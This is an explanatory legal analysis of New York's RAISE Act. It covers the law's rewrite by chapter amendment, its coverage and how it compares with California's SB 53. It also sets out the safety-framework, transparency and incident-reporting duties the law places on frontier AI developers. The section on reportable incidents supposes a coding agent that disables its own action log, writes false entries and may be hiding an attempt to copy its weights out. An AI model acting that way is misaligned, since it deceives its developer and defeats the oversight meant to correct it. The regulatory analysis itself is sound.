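# The amendments to New York's RAISE Act and the division of enforcement between the Department of Financial Services and the Attorney General

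## What the RAISE Act is and how it came to be rewritten after signing

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 as Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law, sections 1420 to 1429. It applies to the companies that train such models, with the heaviest duties on those with revenues above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe from their models. They must also register with the state and pay for the Act's administration. Every covered developer must publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it and report critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours. Section 1420 lists four kinds of event that count as critical safety incidents.

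Lawmakers gave their reasons in the findings that open S. 8828, the bill that contains the current text (New York State Senate, 2026). They wrote that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but that some companies disclose too little or do so inconsistently, and that the state needs to learn of incidents promptly if dangerous abilities emerge in new models. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a blunter warning from an earlier statement of purpose, which describes a world in which people use AI for "devastating cyberattacks" and for help in making biological weapons, and in which AI gets around its developers' controls.

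The Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers, will administer the Act through a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The governor appoints the department's superintendent. The Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, is elected statewide rather than appointed by the governor, and can sue large developers for civil penalties.

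### How a chapter amendment works

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act twice, in two quite different versions. The reason is a New York practice called the chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill after the legislature agrees to pass a second bill changing it. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide from a group that campaigns for open state government, and the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process* between them explain the steps:

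1. The governor's staff negotiate changes with the leaders of both houses and the bill's sponsors, in private.
2. The governor signs the original bill exactly as the legislature passed it, and it receives a chapter number in that year's laws. An approval memorandum usually goes with the signature. In it the governor explains the decision and outlines the agreed changes, sometimes without the specifics. No rule requires a memorandum, but a written one becomes part of the bill's legislative history.
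3. A legislator, typically the original sponsor, introduces a second bill under a new number, and both houses vote on it. Most of these bills pass between January and March.
4. The governor signs the second bill, and only then do the changes become law.

The agreement has no legal force. Reinvent Albany calls it a handshake, though the group knows of no chapter amendment that anyone later stopped or vetoed. The original bill remains the law until the governor signs the amendment, even if everyone expects it to change.

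### From the June 2025 bill to the final text

In her approval memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill the legislature had passed in June 2025 "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She wrote that she was signing it on the basis of an agreement with the legislature about "certain clarifications". According to the memorandum, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), these included published frameworks with standardized criteria, incident reports within 72 hours and a new office to receive the reports.

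Although the changes were described as "clarifications," City & State New York (2025) reported that they amounted to a rewrite based on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The two bills moved as follows, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* for the first, BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* for the second, and Legilist's *A 9449* for the introduction of the Assembly version.

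| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The legislature passes the June 2025 bill (S. 6953-B / A. 6453-B); the Senate vote is 58 to 1 |
| 9 December 2025 | The legislature delivers it to the governor |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs it as chapter 699 of 2025, with Approval Memo 76 |
| 6 January 2026 | Assemblymember Alex Bores introduces the chapter amendment as A. 9449 |
| 8 January 2026 | The Senate version, S. 8828, goes to committee; its sponsor is Senator Andrew Gounardes |
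| 28 January 2026 | The Senate passes S. 8828 |
| 25 February 2026 | The Assembly substitutes S. 8828 for A. 9449 |
| 11 March 2026 | The Assembly passes S. 8828 |
| 20 March 2026 | The legislature delivers it to the governor |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs it as chapter 96 of 2026 |
| 1 January 2027 | The final text takes effect |

The six-month gap in 2025 was possible because a New York governor's deadline for acting on a bill runs from delivery, not passage. The substitution in February was routine. Both houses must pass an identical bill before it can go to the governor, so the Assembly took up the Senate's bill in place of its own, A. 9449. As a result, A. 9449 appears to have stalled.

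The second section of S. 8828 repeals the whole Article 44-B from the June 2025 bill and replaces it with a new Article 44-B, the final text. Provisions of the June 2025 bill remain only where the drafters included them again. The two articles have the same number and title, and their section numbers overlap, so a citation that doesn't specify the version can be misread. Section 1422 contained the penalties in the June 2025 bill but contains the reporting duties in the final text, which has the penalties in section 1427. The rule on geographical scope moved from section 1424 to section 1425.

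Much of the legal commentary from December 2025 also describes the superseded version, and some of it was wrong even then. Davis Wright Tremaine's alert from that month lists a test based on $100 million of computing costs, which the final text does not contain. It also lists a mandatory annual audit by an independent third party, which is in neither version. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that lawmakers had removed the audit requirement by amendment before the bill passed.

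### The eight days in March 2026

The governor signed the rewrite, S. 8828, eight days after the original version was due to take effect. The last section of the June 2025 bill, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set the effective date as "the ninetieth day after it shall have become a law", which was 19 March 2026, counting from 19 December 2025. S. 8828 had passed both houses by then but did not reach the governor until 20 March.

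Some observers took that date at face value. Berman and Oberfield had written in December that the law would be enforceable 90 days after signing. In Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* records the June 2025 bill as coming into force on 19 March. A separate entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force*, gives the Act's status from that day as "in grace period".

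The state's own records do not settle the matter. The codified law on the legislature's website, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), dates from a revision of 3 April 2026 and shows only the new article, with the note "NB Effective January 1, 2027". Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), an unofficial copy of one section of the old article, still ends with "NB Effective March 19, 2026". This is good evidence that the June 2025 bill had entered the code with a March date. The April revision replaced that text without mentioning the days in between.

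Section 3 of S. 8828 replaces the ninetieth-day rule in the 2025 chapter with an effective date of 1 January 2027. Section 5 makes that change effective immediately, on 27 March 2026, but the repeal of the old article and the addition of the new one take effect only when the 2025 chapter does. Neither section applies retroactively to 19 March.

On a literal reading, then, the June 2025 bill was in force for eight days. A large developer that released a frontier model during that time without the written safety protocol the bill required would have broken the law, with a maximum penalty of $10 million for a first violation. The argument for this reading is hard to dismiss, because the original bill is ordinarily the law until the governor signs the amendment. It seems weaker to argue that the old article stayed in force for the rest of 2026 because a law that has already started cannot be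 postponed and the repeal doesn't take effect until January 2027. The evident purpose of section 3 was to postpone the whole scheme, and the state's code treats the Act as not yet effective. No court has ruled on either argument, and an Attorney General seems unlikely to spend much effort on a claim under provisions that both houses had already voted to replace.

### Which models and developers the Act covers

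The Act's coverage depends first on whether a model is a frontier model, defined as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A foundation model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

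The June 2025 bill also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. MultiState notes that the final text leaves these out. A distilled model now counts only if it meets the 10^26 threshold itself.

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so a developer can qualify before it has a finished model to release. The definition also requires that the same person "has used, or intends to use" computing power at the threshold level. The natural reading is that a business that only hosts someone else's model, builds an app on it or fine-tunes it lightly is not a frontier developer, because it has not itself done training on that scale. The text is less clear about a business that heavily modifies another company's model, because the operations in the "original training run"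 count toward the model's total no matter who carried them out.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a laboratory with no sales of its own qualifies if its parent's revenue exceeds the threshold. A start-up with $400 million in revenue does not qualify, regardless of its funding, the power of its model or its spending on training. Revenue in 2026 therefore determines which developers are large when the Act takes effect.

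Most of the duties turn on the idea of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
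- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Because the definition requires a "single incident," a model that ran thousands of unconnected small frauds, with losses of $2 billion in total, would arguably fall outside it. Under Section 1423, a fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so stock-market losses after an AI accident do not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

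Section 1420 also excludes some risks from the definition. Information from a model does not count if people could already find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Lawful federal government activity does not count either, and harm from a frontier model in combination with other software counts only if the model materially contributed to it. The first exclusion may be the most contested in practice, because much of the worry about weapons concerns a model's ability to gather and explain scattered public facts. The text does not specify whether such an explanation is "substantially similar" to its sources.

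Section 1425 limits the Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". The Act therefore covers a California developer that offers a frontier model to customers in New York. Releasing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, for others to download and modify also fits the definition of deployment, and the Act has no exemption for open models. Giving a model to outside testers mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A model that a company trains and uses only outside New York, and offers to nobody in the state, appears to fall outside the Act. MultiState suggests that the geographical limit could help the state defend the law against a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine against state laws that unduly burden interstate trade.

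Section 1426 exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, so a university that trained a frontier model as a commercial product could not rely on the exemption. The academic exemption in the June 2025 bill covered accredited institutions anywhere, but the wording of the final text leaves out universities in other states. The other exemption covers Empire AI, a research consortium that the state helps to fund, and a related institute defined in the state's economic development law. Government agencies also appear to be outside the Act, because only a "person" can be a frontier developer and the Act defines that word to cover individuals, businesses and nongovernmental organizations.

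## What the final text took from California and what New York kept or dropped

The final text takes most of its duties, and its definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk, almost word for word from California's SB 53. The June 2025 bill had instead covered developers according to how much they spent on training and prohibited them from releasing a model that was too dangerous. Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with California's wording. The final text is her proposal plus the changes that the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated back into the bill in December 2025.

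### How the deal was made

The technology industry had six months to lobby the governor between the bill's passage and her signature. In *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act and Support New York AI Innovators*, the trade association NetChoice argued that the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules and punish developers for what criminals do with their tools. It also objected that forcing companies to publish safety documents is unconstitutional compelled speech. AI companies and start-ups instead pressed for major changes and suggested SB 53 as the model, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

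Both opponents and supporters of the bill spent or raised political money. Issie Lapowsky (2025), who broke the news of the governor's proposal in the publication Transformer, reported that the American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, had spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in New York in 2025. Leading the Future, a political fund with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress, the same week the governor's proposal became known. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the advertisement had scared Hochul. But Bores had also recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign. Her spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions, and the public record does not show whether they did.

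Parents who supported the bill also wrote to Hochul, urging her to sign it as passed in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025). They described the bill as a basic duty of care, like that in any other industry, and warned that without it companies could keep hiding critical failures.

On 9 December Hochul sent the legislature a marked-up bill. She had replaced the original text with language that, according to Axios, was nearly identical to SB 53. Her version dropped the release ban and the rule on distilled models. She had until 20 December to act, and Lapowsky's sources described the message to the sponsors as "Take it or leave it." They also said the proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, had asked for, since Tech:NYC had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. Tech:NYC declined to comment.

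The two sides seemed stuck at first, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors then won several changes to the governor's draft:

- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and a reasonable belief that one has happened is enough to start the clock.
- Safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" risks, where California's must describe how it "approaches" them.
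- A new state office administers the law, with wider powers than its California counterpart.
- The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Davis Wright Tremaine noted reports that Hochul had wanted a flat $1 million.

The sponsors did not get back the release ban, the distillation rule or the test based on training costs.

Hochul complained in the approval memorandum that the June 2025 bill was not specific enough, which was a fair criticism of its wording. The bill called for "appropriate safeguards" against "unreasonable risk" and defined neither phrase. But the final text is specific mainly about which subjects a developer must write about. It sets no maximum level of risk and no test that a model must pass. If vagueness had been the only problem, the drafters could have kept the release ban and defined unreasonable risk. Her complaint therefore explains the new list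 of subjects better than the loss of the ban.

Hochul promised in the memorandum that when an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer's incident report could describe "limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge". Berman and Oberfield took this as a way of softening liability. S. 8828 has no such clause, but the omission probably matters little, because a report needs only a short and plain statement of what happened, and the developer can still say what it doesn't know.

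### The three texts compared

The table uses the text of S. 6953-B and S. 8828 on the New York State Senate's website. For SB 53, it uses the unofficial copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws, titled *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | June 2025 bill | SB 53 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing to train such models | All frontier developers, with more duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53, with New York's geographical limit and research exemptions |
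| Harm threshold | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety document | Safety and security protocol, in place before deployment | Frontier AI framework describing how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Framework describing "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
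| Transparency report for each model | None | Due at or before deployment | Same as SB 53 |
| False statements | Prohibited if knowing, in or about the required documents; includes omissions | Prohibited if materially false or misleading, unless reasonable and in good faith | Same as SB 53 |
| Limit on releasing a dangerous model | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
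| Independent audit | None | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes | None |

The switch from spending to revenue frees some developers from the full requirements and subjects others to them. The June 2025 bill would have applied in full to a start-up that had spent $300 million on training frontier models and had $50 million in revenue. Under the final text, the same start-up would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have to publish basic facts about each model and report incidents, but it would not need a framework. City & State New York pointed out that AI companies often raise billions before they earn much, and that the spending test would also have covered Chinese developers with low revenues.

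The final text also covers some models that the June 2025 bill would have left out, though this has had less attention. Under the June 2025 bill, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in computing, at average cloud prices when training began. If a company with $10 billion in revenue trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations when that much cloud computing cost $60 million, the final text would cover the model in full, but the June 2025 bill would not have covered it. Such cases become more likely every year as computing gets cheaper.

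The June 2025 bill went further on distilled models, covering those that cost more than $5 million in computing. Lapowsky reported that the drafters wanted to make sure it covered companies like China's DeepSeek, which had reportedly used distillation to train its models. One of her sources complained that "they just let China off the hook."

The definition of harm became broader in some ways and narrower in others. The final text cut the casualty threshold by about half and added a model's evasion of human control as a separate category of catastrophic harm. But it also added a "single incident" requirement and limited the crimes a model might commit autonomously to cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft, whereas the June 2025 bill covered almost any serious crime. When a human misused a model, the June 2025 bill counted the harm only if the developer's activities were a substantial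 factor in it, the misuse was a foreseeable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that the final text replaces this with a broader standard, which requires only that the model would "materially contribute" to the harm.

This breadth burdens developers less than it would have under the June 2025 bill, which used critical harm as the basis for a ban. The final text mostly uses catastrophic risk to determine what a developer has to assess and write about.

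### The release ban, audits and test records

Section 1421(2) of S. 6953-B barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Another clause required appropriate safeguards before deployment. The bill defined "deploy" to include using a model, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so on a plain reading the ban also stopped a developer from running a dangerous model in its own business. In the final text, deployment means only making a model available to someone else.

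Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under strict liability, which normally means liability regardless of how careful the defendant was. That label seems too strong, because whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on the developer's precautions. The Attorney General would not, however, have had to prove that the developer knew of the risk.

Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense of legislative oversight* raises a better objection, arguing that the bill gave the Attorney General "extraordinary discretion" to determine which risks were unreasonable. Strictly speaking, a court would have decided that after the Attorney General sued. But a developer has to choose a release date long before any judge rules, and there is no settled way to measure the chance that a model will help someone build a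 weapon. A cautious company might have held back a model that was safe enough, while a company more willing to risk a lawsuit could have released the same model.

The case for the ban is that developers otherwise set their own limits. Lapowsky wrote that the California wording does not stop a company from releasing a model that fails its safety tests. That is generally true, but a developer must still comply with its own framework. If the framework commits the company to withhold any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons until it has working safeguards, releasing one without them would break the law in both states. If the framework requires senior managers only to "consider" the test results, the same release is lawful once they have done so. The final text therefore enforces any release limit a developer writes for itself but doesn't require it to write one.

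City & State New York reported that the compromise would replace the ban with a requirement that developers include a warning in their safety plans. S. 8828 contains no duty to warn. Its closest requirement is that large developers publish a summary of risk assessments with each new model.

The first version of the bill, which the New York State Senate printed in March 2025, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have listed any failures to comply, and the developer would have published the report with redactions. The bill also would have protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, and required some developers to publish a safety protocol before training began. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement before passage, and the other provisions were also gone by June, so Hochul's rewrite did not remove any of them.

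The final text requires only disclosure about outside checks. A framework must describe how the developer handles "using third parties" to assess risk, and large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each model. A developer may be able to state that it uses none. The phrase "using third parties" seems to imply some use, but the extent of evaluators' involvement can be zero, and a court would probably hesitate to find an audit requirement in a clause about description.

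The final text also drops two rules from the New York State Senate's June 2025 bill. The first let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division obtain a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The second required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. An investigator who doubts a published test result may now find that the developer was not required to keep the details of the test.

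### What a frontier AI framework must cover

Only large frontier developers need a framework. Under section 1421 it must describe in detail how the developer handles these ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
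3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need new disclosures;
7. securing unreleased model weights against theft and tampering;
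8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that it carries out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The June 2025 bill required developers to publish their safety plans before releasing a model. The final text doesn't repeat that deadline, and Andrews wrote in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that developers no longer have to publish before release. However, the new duty applies to any large frontier developer, whether or not it is releasing a model, and a company can become one by starting to train a frontier model. On that reading, a company may need a published framework months before it has anything to release.

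The developer must also "implement" and "comply with" the framework. The June 2025 bill required companies only to implement their protocols, which arguably meant the same thing, but the final text makes the duty to comply explicit and section 1427 makes a breach punishable. This is probably the strongest duty in the Act, but it gives companies a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague unless the state insists on detail, because a promise of "appropriate" testing is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise of two rounds of outside testing before every release.

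Under the final text, developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The June 2025 bill had no 30-day limit and required no justification.

The 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework leaves a gap. A company could relax its testing rules on 1 June, release a model under the relaxed rules on 2 June, publish the new framework on 30 June and, on a literal reading, meet the deadline. The Attorney General could reply that the company must comply with its published framework, which was the old one until 30 June. The text supports either reading. The company would also be taking a risk with the report it must publish for the model on 2 June, which has to summarize the steps it took to meet the framework. The report would be misleading if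 it implied that the old rules still applied.

### Transparency reports, redactions and false statements

Every frontier developer, including small ones, must provide the transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

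Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments for the model, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. They can publish these in a system card or model card, technical documents that many laboratories already release with a new model. The main change for them is that omitting the safety results becomes unlawful. Small developers can comply by publishing a page of basic facts that doesn't cover risk.

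How often a developer must publish reports depends partly on what counts as a "substantially modified" model, which the Act largely leaves to the developer. A company that updates its model every few weeks could set a threshold high enough that it publishes only a few reports a year. Its framework must describe in detail how it decides, so outsiders can at least see what threshold it uses.

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The Act doesn't specify when the five years start, though publication is the natural starting point. In that case, a company that published a framework in January 2027 could discard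 the original in January 2032. Under the June 2025 bill, if the company stopped deploying the model in January 2030, it would have had to keep the unredacted protocol until January 2035.

Section 1421 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans have an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and the statement must meet both conditions. If an executive sincerely tells a journalist that a model can't help with bioweapons, but never read the company's test results showing that it can, the statement was made in good faith but probably wasn't reasonable.

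This ban is in most respects tougher than the one in the June 2025 bill, which prohibited only statements that the developer knew were false or misleading, and only in or about the documents the law required. The new wording doesn't require knowledge and isn't limited to particular documents, so it appears to cover interviews, advertisements and posts by company accounts. But the June 2025 bill expressly included omissions, whereas under the final text the Attorney General would have to argue that an omission made a statement misleading. The Act also doesn't make clear who has to prove good faith. The first ban covers small developers, but the penalties in section 1427 apply only to large ones.

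### Where New York's wording differs from California's

Most lawyers who have compared the two laws see little difference in these duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls the frameworks and transparency reports "identical". Gluck thinks "handles" and "approaches" may be equivalent, since the same list follows each word, though she says "handles" may point slightly more toward actual practice. She seems right that the two words differ little, if at all, because both states already require a company to implement and comply with what it writes.

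The words "in detail" could change what a developer must publish, though neither comparison discusses them. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a New York framework without detail is arguably not compliant. For example, a framework might say of outside testing, "We engage independent experts where appropriate." That describes the company's approach, so it may be enough in California, but it is hard to call it a detailed description. The drafting history supports giving the phrase some weight, because the legislature started from California's sentence and added two words that its negotiators had asked for. On the other side, Hochul presented the law as a match for California's, and "detail" has no obvious minimum. A judge might well refuse to penalize a company that had covered all ten subjects in good faith.

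The new office could settle the question by issuing a rule that lists what a detailed description must include, because section 1429 allows it to make rules to implement the Act. Such a rule would have more practical effect than argument over the phrase's ordinary meaning.

New York also left out three smaller provisions of SB 53. The first encourages developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. Omitting it has no legal effect, since encouragement creates no duty. The second instructs courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, and its absence slightly helps a developer arguing for a narrow reading of "in detail". Under the third, California's law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In New York, a developer whose federal contract requires secrecy would have to rely on the redaction rule,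 which covers national security but doesn't mention contracts.

The largest difference is that the final text omits the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported. New York's section 1424 only preserves whatever rights employees have under other laws. This is a serious gap because the Act relies heavily on companies describing themselves honestly, and employees are often the only people who can tell when a company isn't following its framework.

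### Reactions to the deal

Gounardes told City & State New York that the result was "the strongest law in the country". The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), based this claim on the detailed safety plans, the 72-hour deadline, the higher fines and the new office funded by developer fees. The office is the best support for the claim. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that California gave its agency no comparable general power to make rules. New York can therefore add to its disclosure requirements without a new statute, which matters because a list of subjects from 2025 could soon be out of date. But the lack of whistleblower rules weakens the claim, and New York's requirements for published safety documents are only a few words stronger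 than California's.

Bores claimed more modestly that the deal showed SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The bill's supporters had feared it would become one, and one of Lapowsky's sources had warned that copying California would turn a law meant as a floor into a ceiling. The sponsors did prevent an exact copy, and other states now have an example of a legislature adding to SB 53. Travis Hall, director for state engagement at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, similarly told Andrews that the New York and California laws were "the starting point, not the finish line".

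Critics of the compromise compare it with the bill the legislature passed, and they are plainly right that Hochul weakened it, because the one rule that could have stopped a release is gone. They also argue that the law is largely redundant. Lapowsky noted that large developers already had to meet SB 53's requirements because of their presence in California, so a New York copy would mainly let a second attorney general punish violations. One of her sources, discussing the governor's opening proposal before the sponsors won their changes, saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it. Even after the signing, Berman and Oberfield concluded that New York's law "does not advance substantively further" than California's. They are close to correct about the framework and the transparency report, but they undervalue the faster incident reports and the rulemaking power.

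Most of the industry comment was favorable. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed "clearer expectations for companies operating across state lines". OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called the pairing of New York and California a big step in the right direction, though he still preferred a single federal standard. Anthropic also expressed support. Hochul also pointed to consistency between the states, describing the two laws as "a unified benchmark" in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

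Matching rules benefit the public as well as developers. If a laboratory writes one framework for both states, its safety staff spend less time on paperwork, and outsiders can compare companies against the same ten subjects. A framework detailed enough for New York should also satisfy California, so the difference in wording adds little work for a developer. Matching rules also weaken the complaint that state laws are a patchwork, which Leading the Future made about the earlier version of the bill.

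The two states' definitions may not stay aligned. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. New York's office will make its own recommendations to New York's legislature from 2028. If California changes its computing threshold as the technology advances and New York doesn't, the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in the other.

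## What developers must report, to whom and how fast

Besides the documents they publish, developers must send the state two kinds of confidential document. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT, generally within 72 hours. Large frontier developers must also send DIGIT summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models inside the company. How much the state learns from the incident reports depends mainly on the definition of an incident, which is narrow.

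### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Section 1420, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists four events.

| Event | Harm that must have happened |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changing or copying out of them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm to people or property |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
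| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under further conditions | None |

Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model is reportable if it causes even a minor injury to one person. Without an injury, even a grave security failure may not be reportable. For example, a developer would have nothing to report if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and nobody got hurt. The theft would become reportable if someone used the stolen model a year later to attack a hospital and injured patients.

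The Act is less clear about how much harm the second category requires. The natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materializes only when the harm reaches the Act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But if a terrorist used a model's expert help to make a pathogen that could have killed thousands, and it killed six people, one could argue that those deaths were harm from a catastrophic risk that partly materialized. The other categories wouldn't clearly cover the incident, because a model that obeys a terrorist is not obviously out of control.

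Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, take the narrower view and call the bar exceptionally high for a duty that imposes so little burden. They argue that if companies report only disasters, the state will learn little it wouldn't have known anyway. Their argument is convincing for an event that kills 50 people, but less so for a single injury, where outsiders may not know that a frontier model was involved.

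The June 2025 bill had a wider definition that covered both known cases of critical harm and events suggesting that a model could cause such harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. One such event was a model acting on its own without a user's request. The law firm Jones Walker lists others, including the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical controls and unauthorized use of a model. None of these required an injury. When the drafters adopted SB 53's definition, they gave up most of the state's chance to learn about near misses. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, is closer to the old approach because three of its four triggers require no harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out.

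### When a model deceives its developer

Because the fourth category is the only one that doesn't require harm, it is the one most likely to give the state an early warning. It has five elements, and an event must meet all of them:

1. **The model "uses deceptive techniques."** The Act doesn't define the phrase. Falsifying a record of its own actions would seem to qualify, while an honest mistake would not.
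2. **The deception is against the frontier developer.** A model that lies to a customer or tricks another company does not meet this element by doing so.
3. **The deception serves to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** This implies some purpose on the model's part, which is hard to prove, though a model's written reasoning may be evidence of it.
4. **It happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".** Developers often test whether a model will deceive them when it has the chance. Without this exclusion, they would have to consider a report every time such a test worked.
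5. **It happens in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".** The Act doesn't specify what the increase is measured against. The developer's most recent risk assessment is one sensible baseline.

If a coding agent that a developer uses for everyday work switches off the log of its own actions and writes false entries to cover the gap, that plausibly satisfies the first four elements. The fifth would be difficult to show if the agent was hiding a failed software test, but the case would be much stronger if it was hiding an attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server.

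Short summaries of this category can mislead. The law firm O'Melveny leaves out the last two elements when it describes the matching category in SB 53, which makes the category look far broader than it is. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the California duty too narrowly, as limited to incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm.

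Arnold and Llerena object that the elements make reporting depend on facts that may not be known until somebody has investigated, such as whether a model was deceptive or whether the event points to greater danger. The purpose of a report is to get that information to the government. New York's law reduces this problem slightly, because a developer must report once it reasonably believes that all five elements are met and can't wait for proof.

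### What starts the 72-hour clock

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), either of two events starts the clock:

- the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred; or
- the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

The natural reading is that the earlier of these two triggers governs, although the section joins them with "or" and doesn't specify this. If a developer could always wait for its own determination, the second trigger would have no effect.

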